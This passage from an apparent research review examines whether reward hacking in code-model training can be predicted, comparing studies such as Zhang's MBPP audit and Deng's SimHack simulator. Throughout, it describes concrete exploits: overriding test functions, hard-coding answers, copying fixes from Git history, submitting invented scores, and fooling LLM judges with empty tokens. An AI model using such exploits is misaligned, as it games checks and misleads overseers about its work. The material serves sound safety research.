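The examples also influenced which exploit became common. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The environment allowed both exploits, so each model's initial tendencies apparently determined which one training amplified.

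Khalifa and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned models learned to hack within 100 steps, but in their results the hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models. To test whether these models had seen too few hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began later with the 5% set than with the other two. In Llama3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with all three sets, so the share of hacks affected only the timing. In the two Qwen models, the 5% set also led to a lower final rate.

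The clearest example from ordinary programming problems involves Qwen3-4B, trained on medium and hard exercises from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would check the solution, `run_tests()`, but did not include its code. The environment had a deliberate flaw that the model was not told about. If the model defined its own `run_tests()`, the verifier would use that version.

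Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such attempt every four steps, so the wait for the first one was short. Most of the time passed while hacking grew more frequent, and it became regular after 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, the model hacked in about 79% of attempts on a separate set of problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Models trained without the flaw hacked in about 0% of attempts.

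Egashira and colleagues did not see this kind of growth in a rare, harmful behaviour with their rare phrases. Correct answers may have competed less with the exploit here, because LeetCode exercises are harder to master than sums. The exploit also worked on every problem in the set, so rewarding it on one problem could make it more likely on the others.

Sixteen attempts before training would have had only a 1.4% chance of including this exploit. Its initial rate also would not have shown when hacking would increase sharply. Deng and colleagues studied the same kind of loophole and found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts were hacks.

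## Whether accidental passes predict what training rewards

The case for predicting reward hacking from a model's ordinary attempts depends on three premises:

- Training can reinforce only programs that the policy writes.
- At the start of training, the wrong programs that it writes are honest mistakes.
- The wrong programs that earn reward later on are much like the ones that earned it at the start.

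If all three are true, a developer can find where training will reward wrong code by sampling the untrained model and noting the tasks on which its mistakes pass. Hiring an attacker as well would add little, because training can't reward an exploit that the model never writes.

### Can training reinforce only what the policy writes?

Each update uses only rollouts that the policy has just produced, so training can reward only exploits that the policy already samples. The starting model may also set a broader limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current training of this kind does not give models fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that their abilities stay within the limits of the model they started from. If the same applies to exploits, a large enough sample from the untrained model would contain every exploit that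 training could bring out. But that sample might have to include millions of programs, and an audit usually draws a handful per task.

Other researchers think that training can produce patterns that repeated sampling from the original model does not. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the two views using short word sequences from a model's rollouts. As training went on, more of these sequences had already appeared in earlier correct answers and fewer were new, which fits the view that training mostly strengthens patterns the model already has. But the paper also finds that learning from failed attempts encourages exploration. That makes sense, because lowering the probability of a failed answer raises the probability of others, possibly including some the model has never written. Word sequences are a crude measure of novelty, though,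 because a new program can consist entirely of familiar phrases.

An update can also encourage behaviour that it did not reward. In the LeetCode experiment described earlier, where a model could replace the function that tested its code, the researchers tried removing every successful hack before it could influence training. Hacking still rose from almost nothing to 0.9% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to attempted hacks, which they did not remove and which became more common. For example, a correct solution that also replaced the test function still earned its reward. The effect was small, but it means that an exploit can spread without earning reward if the policy earns reward for something similar.

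### Are the first wrong programs honest mistakes?

This depends on the model. As described earlier, one model that EleutherAI had fine-tuned on exploits often cheated without being asked, while another rarely did. The group also found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Its Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. Fine-tuned GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

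Results from one family of models may therefore be a poor guide to another, and most of the published evidence comes from the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

Even if a policy's first false passes are all accidental, training may later reward something else. Testing this requires a record of what passed before and during training.

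### Zhang's experiment

Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computing, and changed only the tests. One set earned reward for passing MBPP's original tests, and the other for passing the extended tests. All runs used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and lasted 400 steps.

Zhang first ran the experiment on the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, then repeated it with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model had five runs with each set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, writing down the measurements and the criteria for success before seeing the results.

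The audit before training uses 16 programs per task, so 250 tasks require only 4,000 programs per model. During training, Zhang calculated the same false-pass share among the rollouts that earned reward.

The training runs were also small, which limited what the experiment could have detected. By our calculation from Zhang's totals, each run had about 6,400 rollouts, or 16 per step, so each task came up only about three times.

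### Where the false passes appeared

The tasks with the most false passes before training mostly also had the most during training. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Task difficulty does not explain this, because the correlation was still 0.79 after Zhang adjusted for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model.

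The audit of the Qwen model found at least one false pass on 77 of the 250 tasks. In training, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts on those tasks were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The gap was similar for the DeepSeek model and somewhat smaller for the Llama model.

The false passes were also concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes, which makes sampling 4,000 programs well worth the effort.

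Training turned up false passes on 74 tasks that the audit's 16 samples had suggested were clean. Since only 2.1% of rewarded rollouts on unflagged tasks were false passes, most of these misses were probably small, but a few were not, mainly on hard tasks where few of the samples passed.

Some of the correlation comes from the method, because Zhang used the same pair of test suites to find false passes before training and to count them afterwards. If an extended test wrongly rejects correct programs, it does so both times, and the task ranks high on both lists even though its original tests are fine.

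### How many of them were really wrong

Zhang examined the suspected false passes to find out how much this mattered. Two attempts to check a sample failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the second, 6 of 20 programs that Zhang had classified as wrong were not clearly wrong. Zhang then classified every false pass that had earned reward in the Qwen runs, using written, human-approved rules for each task.

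The rules excused a program if it failed the extended tests for one of four reasons:

- An extended test rejected correct behaviour.
- The test used an input that the task does not allow. One task requires a whole number, for instance, but three of its extra tests supply decimals.
- The reference solution followed a convention that the task never mentions.
- The program was correct but too slow.

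As Zhang found more legitimate reasons to excuse programs, the share counted as definitely wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to the 47.57% given earlier. That last figure has a wide uncertainty range, from about 36% to 61%, because the false passes are clustered on a few tasks. The corresponding shares were 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, whose programs Zhang checked less thoroughly.

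If we instead calculate the share for each task and average over tasks, 81% of the Qwen model's false passes were wrong. The two averages differ so much because most of the excused programs come from a few tasks with faulty extended tests. These tasks can therefore appear near the top of a developer's repair list even though the stricter check needs repairing. The audit is good at finding where two test suites disagree, but someone still has to read the programs to decide which suite is at fault.

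### Why Zhang thinks training selected existing mistakes

False passes did not become a larger share of the rewarded rollouts. For the Qwen model, they made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model.

This is a little surprising, because GRPO sometimes reinforced only wrong or suspect code. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass. That percentage didn't grow either.

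Zhang also compared trained and untrained models on 11 tasks that kept producing false passes, each with a characteristic wrong output. On 9 of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. The count ranges from 7 to 10 depending on how one averages over the three models, but most of these mistakes clearly existed before training.

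The Qwen model also did not settle on a particular wrong program. On the task that produced the most persistent false passes, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different from one another. A targeted search of all three models' false passes found no signs of deliberate hacking.

Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The share of false passes among passing programs would also stay steady under Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, because false passes and correct programs would grow in proportion.

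Because 400 steps may be too few, Zhang preregistered 12 new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, three for each model on each set of tests. Both models kept getting better at the tasks, but the overall share of false passes did not grow in either, and neither did the share of groups in which every pass was false.

The DeepSeek result is stronger than the Llama result. The DeepSeek runs could reliably have detected growth of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. For the Llama model, a rise of about four points would have gone undetected 63% of the time.

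The longer runs also do little to rule out rare exploits. If the extra runs used the same 16 rollouts per step, as their totals suggest, each had 12,800 rollouts. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 rollouts would be absent from more than a quarter of runs of that length and from about half of the shorter ones. Even if it appeared once, it would have little time to become common.

Gupta and Joshi classify Zhang's result as involving errors that the policy cannot exploit. We think that goes too far, because a policy could pass MBPP's few fixed tests by writing a table of the expected answers. The experiment shows only that these small models did not learn to do this in the training they had.

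### How much ability the models lost

The weak tests made training look much more successful than it was. The Qwen model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward with the original tests than with the extended tests. But on 292 tasks that it had not trained on, scored with extended tests, the version trained on the extended tests was only 0.20 points ahead. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

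That bound still allows a substantial loss. Both versions improved by only about 2 points on these tasks over all of training, so a loss of 0.75 points would equal more than a third of that improvement. Weak tests could also do more harm in training that teaches a model more.

Zhang looked for a larger loss on the 47 unfamiliar MBPP tasks whose own tests were weak. The Qwen version trained on the extended tests led by 1.60 points on those tasks and by almost nothing on the other 81 MBPP tasks. However, five tasks accounted for 60% of that lead, and the difference was reversed for the DeepSeek model. Zhang treats this result as exploratory, and it is probably best to ignore it.

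*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports a larger difference in a similar comparison. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, once with tests from the existing TACO dataset and once with stronger tests of their own. On 105 unfamiliar problems, the model solved 38.48% before training, 36.95% after training with the TACO tests and 39.42% after training with the stronger tests. With ten attempts per problem, the gap between the two trained versions was wider, at 57.14% with the TACO tests and 64.76% with the stronger ones.

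Contest problems are harder than MBPP, so false passes can make up far more of the reward. On the hardest problems, 82% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong, compared with 44% of those that passed the stronger tests. But the TACO tests also rejected more correct programs, so false passes may not be responsible for all of the difference. With one training run per set of tests and only 105 problems, a gap of 2.5 points could also easily be chance. Together, the two experiments suggest that the loss may grow with task difficulty, but neither establishes it.

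### When a rare exploit overtakes common mistakes

Deng and colleagues provide the main evidence against relying on accidental passes. They collected records of 325 training runs on medium and hard LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in two environments with deliberate loopholes.

In 305 of the runs, the policy could replace the function that tested it, as in the earlier LeetCode experiment. In the other 20, the prompt included a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward just by passing those. The prompt also included an instruction to write "the most minimalist" code that solved the problem, which favors hard-coding.

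For the environment with visible examples, Deng and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every hidden test. A partly correct program that passed the examples but missed some unusual cases did not count. This definition separates most honest mistakes from programs that only reproduce the examples.

Among the programs that passed only the examples, honest mistakes were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated training. A developer who ranked these programs by how often they appeared would therefore have worried more about honest mistakes than about hard-coding.

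One hard-coded program, written for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right answer for each of the three grid sizes in the examples and 0 for any other size. Deng and colleagues estimate that rewarding hacks on this problem did more to encourage hacking on other problems than rewarding hacks on any other problem did. Another of the three most influential cases is less clearly a hack. The program reverses a list of strings and joins them, which could be a sincere attempt at the problem, although it fails all the hidden tests.

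This counts against the third premise but not the other two. The untrained model occasionally wrote hard-coded programs, so a large enough sample of ordinary attempts would have contained some. But the sample could not have shown that these programs would become more frequent during training while the more common mistakes would not.

### Why the starting rate does not give the onset

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the step at which half of the rollouts are hacks. A higher hacking rate before training does not always lead to an earlier onset.

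The main comparison shows that the initial hacking rate alone cannot predict the onset of hacking. It covers eight training recipes that differ in problem order, learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem. All eight start from the same Qwen3-4B model, and so at the same hacking rate, but their onsets differ. Drawing more rollouts per problem could bring onset forward, probably because it gives the policy more chances to find the hack. Starting with easy problems could too, perhaps because the hard problems, where few correct programs compete with the hack, are left until later. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

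This is compatible with the Prime Intellect experiment in which rarer words took longer to spread. The company kept the model, prompt and training settings the same, so starting frequency was the main thing that could affect how fast a word spread. When those vary too, starting frequency is only one of several influences.

Even the hacking rate partway through a run can be a poor guide to later hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes the model directly during training and scores how far it has internalized the flawed reward and how to exploit it. The score rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did. Among checkpoints where hacking was still rare, higher scores were followed by more hacking 20 steps later. When the score was around 0.55, hacking typically reached a quarter of rollouts within about 20 steps, while at 0.15 it took more than 60.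 Developers can use the score only once training has begun, but the results show that two models with the same visible hacking rate may be at very different stages of learning to hack.

### How SimHack works

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset of reward hacking before the full training run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will write a correct program, a hack or something else, and estimates how each training step changes them. It does this without generating any programs.

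The starting probabilities come from ordinary attempts by the untrained model. For the loophole that replaces the test function, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts on each of 992 problems, about a million programs in total and 64 times as many per problem as in Zhang's audit.

SimHack then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for this training step.
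2. For each problem, it randomly draws a group of outcomes from the current probabilities.
3. It gives each outcome a reward and compares it with the rest of its group, much as GRPO does.
4. It uses these results to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those that did not come up.

The last step is what allows a hack to spread from one problem to another. SimHack stores the effect of training on each problem as two offsets, one for correct programs and one for hacks. An offset is added to the logarithm of the odds of that outcome against "something else". Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is:

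```
new offset = old offset + rate · (A · old offset + b)
```

The values of A and b depend on which outcomes the step produced and on which problems. The b term directly changes the odds of hacking, so a rewarded hack on one problem can raise the odds on another. The A term strengthens or weakens changes that have already built up. SimHack learns how strongly each problem affects the others by fitting these terms to records of real training runs.

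For example, suppose a model initially writes correct programs for a problem 9% of the time, hacks 1% of the time, and does something else 90% of the time. If training raises the offset for hacks to 3 and leaves the offset for correct programs at zero, the odds of a hack against "something else" increase by a factor of e³, or about 20. Hacks then make up 17% of attempts, and correct programs fall to 7.6%, even though their offset did not change.

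The simulator draws outcomes at random, so hacking starts at different points in repeated simulations of the same recipe. Together, these points form a forecast of how early or late hacking might start.

### How well it predicts onset

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe. They then ran 100 simulations of each of the eight recipes for Qwen3-4B and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe.

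On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. The rank correlation between predicted and real onset across the eight recipes was 0.85. For comparison, the researchers used five of the real runs for each recipe to predict the median of the other five, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator did better than five real runs, which give only a rough median because onset varies so much between runs.

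Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, most likely because hacking never became dominant before those runs ended, so there was no real onset to predict. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. With only eight recipes, the true rank correlation could also plausibly be as low as 0.3.

A cautious developer might care more about an unusually early onset than a typical one. SimHack was only slightly better than the five real runs at predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs would reach onset.

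Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four promising orderings of the same problems, then tested them in real training. On average, the onset of reward hacking came 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the models wrote slightly more correct programs before it. This is a stronger test than matching existing runs because it shows that the forecasts can improve a decision.

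The reference runs took about 133 hours on a single A100 GPU. One run of the larger model takes about 49 hours, so the simulator saves computing time once it replaces three such runs, not counting the time spent on the million initial samples.

However, SimHack learns a separate set of effects for each problem, from runs in which the policy had access to the same loophole. Someone must therefore already know about the loophole, be able to detect when the policy uses it, and have trained a smaller model on the same problems. This means SimHack can't be used on a new set of tasks with unknown flaws, whereas Zhang's audit needs only the model and a stricter set of tests.

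### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree about whether ordinary attempts predict reward hacking, but they differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three families, 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters |
| Tasks | 250 short exercises | 950 to 992 medium and hard problems |
| Rollouts per step | About 16 | Usually 256 |
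| Flaw in the verifier | Too few tests, with different gaps on each task | A loophole that works on every task |
| What the study predicts | Which tasks reward false passes | When half of all rollouts are hacks |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate which tasks will reward wrong code during training from when hacking will take over. Zhang shows that ordinary attempts can identify those tasks, but Deng and colleagues show that the initial hacking rate does not determine the timing. A developer could therefore use an audit like Zhang's to repair tests without expecting it to predict when hacking will take over.

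But this does not explain why false passes stayed at the same level in one study while hacking became dominant in the other. Neither study varied the conditions that differ between them, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is the type of flaw, since exploits that work on more tasks spread more easily. Both LeetCode loopholes work on every problem, while the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. SimHack's results fit this, since its forecasts rely on hacking spreading between problems.

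The amount of training probably matters as well. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has 51,200 rollouts, eight times the 6,400 in one of Zhang's 400-step runs. At the starting rate of 0.09% from the earlier LeetCode experiment, a hack would appear about six times in 6,400 rollouts if training didn't make it more common. Zhang's runs might have been too small for such a hack to become common, even if the models had been inclined to use it.

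Model size is a weaker explanation. Deng and colleagues observed hacking in Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model than any Zhang trained. Larger models may well find more exploits, but these two studies don't show it.

The visibility of the tests could also have contributed, since a policy can copy the expected answers only if it has access to them. Visibility alone is unlikely to be enough, because MBPP prompts commonly include one or more tests to specify the function's name, and models trained on MBPP do not always start hard-coding. The request for minimalist code may have mattered more, because a short list of memorised answers comes close to satisfying it.

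Finally, correct programs probably competed less with the hacks for reward on the harder LeetCode problems. On MBPP, about 85% of rewarded rollouts also passed the extended tests, so most of the reward went to correct programs.

A direct test would be fairly easy because Deng and colleagues plan to release their training records. Researchers could calculate the share of false passes for each LeetCode problem before training, as Zhang did for MBPP, and check whether it predicts the problems on which hard-coding first earned reward. If it does, researchers can use ordinary attempts to predict where a general exploit will start, even when they can't predict how far it will spread.

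## Whether exploits found by deliberate search predict what training rewards

The case for using deliberate search to predict reward hacking is that training is also a kind of search. An exploit that passes the tests earns as much reward as a correct solution, and training makes whatever earns reward more common. With enough training, the model should therefore find the exploits an attacker finds, even if it never cheated before training.

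If "enough" has no limit, no finished run can refute this argument, because the policy might always have found the exploit later. It is easier to test the more modest claim that, within a training run, the policy hacks tasks more often if an attacker was able to hack them.

### Full reward and growth

An exploit accepted in an audit by definition earns full reward in training, unless the two use different setups. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the test runner while the policy works and restores it before grading. An exploit that relied on tampering with the test runner in a less protected audit would therefore earn nothing in training.

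Liu and colleagues also found that training made an exploit more common. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on repository tasks that accidentally included each project's later history. The model could use a single Git command to look up the fix it was supposed to write. The share of rollouts that ran a command reaching into the later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The shortcut added 0.30 to the average reward.

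This loophole was already public, so an audit that tried known exploits would have predicted the problem. But ordinary attempts would probably have revealed it too. If 5% of rollouts include such a command, a sample of sixteen has a 56% chance of containing at least one.

Neither approach would have caught the copying by examining the submitted programs, though. A policy that copies the fix submits a correct patch, so stricter tests would accept it and Rajan's audit would discard it for matching the reference. Catching this kind of hacking requires checking how the model obtained the patch.

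### From existing to being sampled

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that if an exploit exists, the policy will sample it. A policy may never produce a very rare exploit before the run ends, even if an attacker could find it by searching deliberately.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a deliberate search for exploits. Xiaomi's team removed leaked solutions from its coding environments and then had a dedicated hacking agent probe them. The agent found many exploits that the team had not observed during training, perhaps because the policy had never used them or because the team had not noticed. The team then repaired the environments until the agent could find no more exploits, so we can't know whether the policy would have found the original ones in a longer run.

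Zeng and colleagues used weaker models to find and fix flaws in Terminal-Bench's verifiers, then attacked the repaired tasks with Claude Opus 5. Its success rate per attempt fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it saw only the task description, but only from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could read the verifier's code. How exposed the repaired tasks remain depends on which exploits a policy finds during training, which these rates don't measure. If it eventually finds everything that an attacker with the verifier's code finds, the tasks are still badly exposed, but if it finds only what an attacker without the code finds, most of the danger is gone.

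### Pass rates on hackable tasks

Rajan tested whether models do unusually well on hackable tasks, using 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. The comparison covers the 49 tasks from the audit described earlier, 28 of which the Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacker hacked in its first run.

Rajan compared hackable tasks only with non-hackable tasks that human raters had given the same difficulty grade. On average, models passed the hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often. The gap was in this direction for 130 of the 134 submissions. But every submission was scored on the same 49 tasks, so if the 28 hackable tasks happened to be easy for some other reason, nearly every model would show the same gap.

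To allow for this, Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of 28 tasks, each with the same mix of difficulty grades as the real set, and calculated the gap for each. At most one set had a gap as large as the real one. The result was the same when the random sets also matched the real set in the size of the reference fix.

A simpler explanation is that an attacker tends to hack tasks that are easy to pass, because it has to pass the tests before it can hack a task. Sonnet 5.5 had found a passing patch, right or wrong, for 32 tasks, including all 28 that it hacked. Models passed those 32 tasks 27.1 points more often than the rest, which is nearly the same gap. Rajan therefore drew new random sets of tasks that also matched the real set in how many the attacker could pass at all. About 9% of them had a gap at least as large as the real set's.

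The last two columns of the table give the share of random sets that did at least as well as the real set, written as a probability:

| Tasks counted as hackable | Gap in pass rate (points) | Matched on difficulty | Also matched on whether the attacker could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (11 tasks) | 7.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5, first run (28) | 28.6 | Below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, first run (14) | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
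| Sonnet 5.5, at least two of three runs (29) | 30.9 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Sonnet 5.5, any of three runs (35) | 36.6 | Below 0.001 | 0.018 |

Combining three runs of the attacker gives better evidence that hackability matters in its own right, with a probability of 0.014 for tasks hacked in at least two runs. This is the lowest of six such probabilities that Rajan reports, so it is somewhat less surprising than it would be alone. The last row also depends on only four tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed but never hacked, because it hacked 35 of the 39 tasks it passed across the three runs. The result is weak for the attacker that did not see the reference fix, which is the attacker most like a policy in training.

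Counting exploits without checking them can make this kind of correlation look stronger. Rajan's original count of 14 hackable tasks included three with only correct fixes. The gap was 14.1 points with those three included and 7.6 without them. Tasks that an attacker solves correctly by accident are probably easy for other models as well, so counting them as hackable widens the gap.

Even a large gap would be only indirect evidence about training. The submissions come from agents taking a benchmark, not from policies training on these tasks. Rajan also counted passes without checking which ones were wrong, so weak tests could raise the pass rate just by letting honest mistakes through. Rajan looked separately at DeepSWE, an agent trained with reinforcement learning that has the same name as the benchmark discussed earlier. It passed 43% of the 14 tasks in the original count and 29% of the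 others, a difference chance could easily explain. The agent had trained on R2E-Gym, not on the tasks being compared, and Rajan makes no claim about what training does.

### Sibling models and harder tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The benchmark logs every command a model runs and every file it opens, then applies fixed rules to identify exploits. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checked submissions, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented scores.

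R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference can be traced to their later training. V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. But this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because V3's examples may have suppressed shortcuts that the pretrained model would have taken. Testing the pretrained model would help distinguish these explanations, but Thaman did not include it.

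The exact figures are also doubtful. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each of the four task groups. With ten instances of six steps in each group, a single exploit would give 1.7%. Even if all 35 of V3's longer task sequences belonged to one group, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 1.1%. The difference between V3 and R1-Zero is probably too large for this problem to reverse, but the precise ratio is unreliable.

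Another of Thaman's comparisons is more relevant to the worst-case estimate. Each task has a harder version with more data, tighter limits and the same opportunities to cheat. No model used exploits less often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder versions, up from 12. An audit that only listed the available exploits would give the same result for both versions, even though models were more likely to cheat on the harder one.

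Thaman then made the environments harder to exploit by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These restrictions are worthwhile, but the models had already finished training, so they could not learn the exploits that remained. A policy trained in the repaired environments might learn them.

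### A flaw that the designers missed

A search before training can also understate the risk, because training may turn up exploits that nobody thought to look for. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark for assistants that use simulated phone apps. The benchmark's verifier compares the actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, has the required content.

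When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks by filling its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like code. In these tasks, the only required action is to send the user an answer. In one case, the policy had to find the contact who appeared most often in the user's calendar. Its message contained a long string of conditional commands and no answer, but the judge accepted it. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the messages.

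Froger and colleagues had a method for testing the verifier that alters a correct sequence of actions and checks that the verdict changes only when it should. They acknowledge that this catches only the behaviour they anticipate. They also labelled 450 runs by hand and found that 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, so 1% were false passes. Those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figure does not show how a policy trained against the verifier would behave. It also probably describes the verifier after its repair, so it does not show how good the original version was.

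Gaia2 does not directly test deliberate search, because Froger and colleagues do not describe using a dedicated attacker, and a capable one might have found the flaw. A language model that reads messages also has weaknesses that an ordinary test suite lacks. But a developer who relied on the designers' list of possible exploits would have missed the one that training rewarded.

### Training on repaired tasks

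A direct test would be to search a set of code tasks for exploits, train a policy on the tasks without repairing them, and check whether the policy hacks the same tasks the attacker did. We found no study that does this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin compared acceptance rates with later hacking in experiments that used language models as graders, and found that the rates alone often predicted the wrong exploit. For code, the closest evidence comes from training on the same tasks with and without repairs.

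The largest such experiment is also from Liu and colleagues. They started with 17,861 repository tasks from three public training sets. For each task, a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. One of these tasks was to fix an image library that raised an error when inverting a black-and-white image. The task's only relevant test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

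A language model then strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks in two runs, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a nearly complete set of SWE-bench Verified tasks at step 200, while the best score in 350 steps for the model trained with the original tests was 55.5%.

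This 3.6-point gap is much larger than the 0.20-point gap in Zhang's MBPP experiment, perhaps partly because every task here had tests that a search had found to be weak. Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, but repeated runs in their other experiments typically differed by about 2 points, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap.

The result supports repairing tasks where a search finds false passes. It does not show that the policy had learned the exploits the search found, because Liu and colleagues measured only scores and how many tasks the model mastered, and they say they did not identify which shortcuts the policy used. Many of the wrong patches were partial fixes that a competent programmer might write, so the stronger tests may have helped mainly by catching ordinary mistakes rather than exploits.

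It is also unclear how many of the known exploits the repairs removed. Before training, Liu and colleagues checked that each new test suite accepted the reference fix and rejected the original buggy code, but not that it rejected a wrong patch that had passed the old suite. They added that check later and have run it on only 20 tasks.

*HARDTESTGEN*, whose training results on contest problems are in the previous section, also measured scores, not hacking. Some of its stronger tests came from a search for weaknesses, in which a language model described flawed programs and wrote inputs that should make them fail. But many of the programs that such tests catch are honest attempts. Among the wrong programs from three models, 30% failed because they were too slow. The better scores after training are therefore weak evidence about deliberate exploits.

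Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, did measure hacking. In 20 controlled experiments on software repositories, they repaired the environments during training. When an automatic check detected a possible exploit, the rollout kept its reward, so the policy had no incentive to hide what it was doing. The system then patched the environment if the patch passed automatic tests that it blocked the exploit and still allowed valid solutions.

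These repairs cut the cumulative rate of reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of unfamiliar tasks that the model could solve within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. This is strong evidence that removing exploits reduces hacking, but the repairs responded to exploits the policy was already using rather than to a list an attacker had made beforehand. Repairing environments only before training worked less well. Lu and colleagues explain that some kinds of flaw become apparent only as the policy improves, so even a thorough search at the start can go out of date during the run.

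## Predicting from both the model and the tests

A deliberate search can show which exploits the tests accept, and ordinary sampling can show how often the policy writes each of them. An exploit earns reward only when the policy writes it on a task where the tests accept it. Its exposure is therefore the product of two rates:

```
exposure                    =  propensity · acceptance rate
rewarded exploits per step  =  rollouts per step · exposure
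```

The acceptance rate is the share of tasks on which the verifier accepts the exploit.

The exposures of all possible exploits add up to the share of rollouts that are false passes, so a count of accidental passes already measures total exposure. But that count includes a rare exploit only if it appears in the sample and also passes. It is easier to measure how often the model writes the exploit separately from how often the tests pass it, because the developer can count the exploit even on tasks where it fails, then run a copy of it on every task.

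### Fourteen ways to fool a mathematics judge

The main evidence that exposure predicts reward hacking comes from mathematics, not code. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a language model as the verifier to decide whether each answer matched a reference answer. Such verifiers sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

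The study covers 14 patterns of this kind. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) is the source of 13 of them. In that paper, a policy learned to fool a fine-tuned judge after about 450 training iterations, sometimes by answering with only a single brace. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance rates by submitting a typical example of each pattern to seven judges on 471 problems. They measured propensity by drawing 4,000 answers from the policy just before reinforcement learning, for each of two sets of problems.

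Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of these 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted every such response would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per training step on average.

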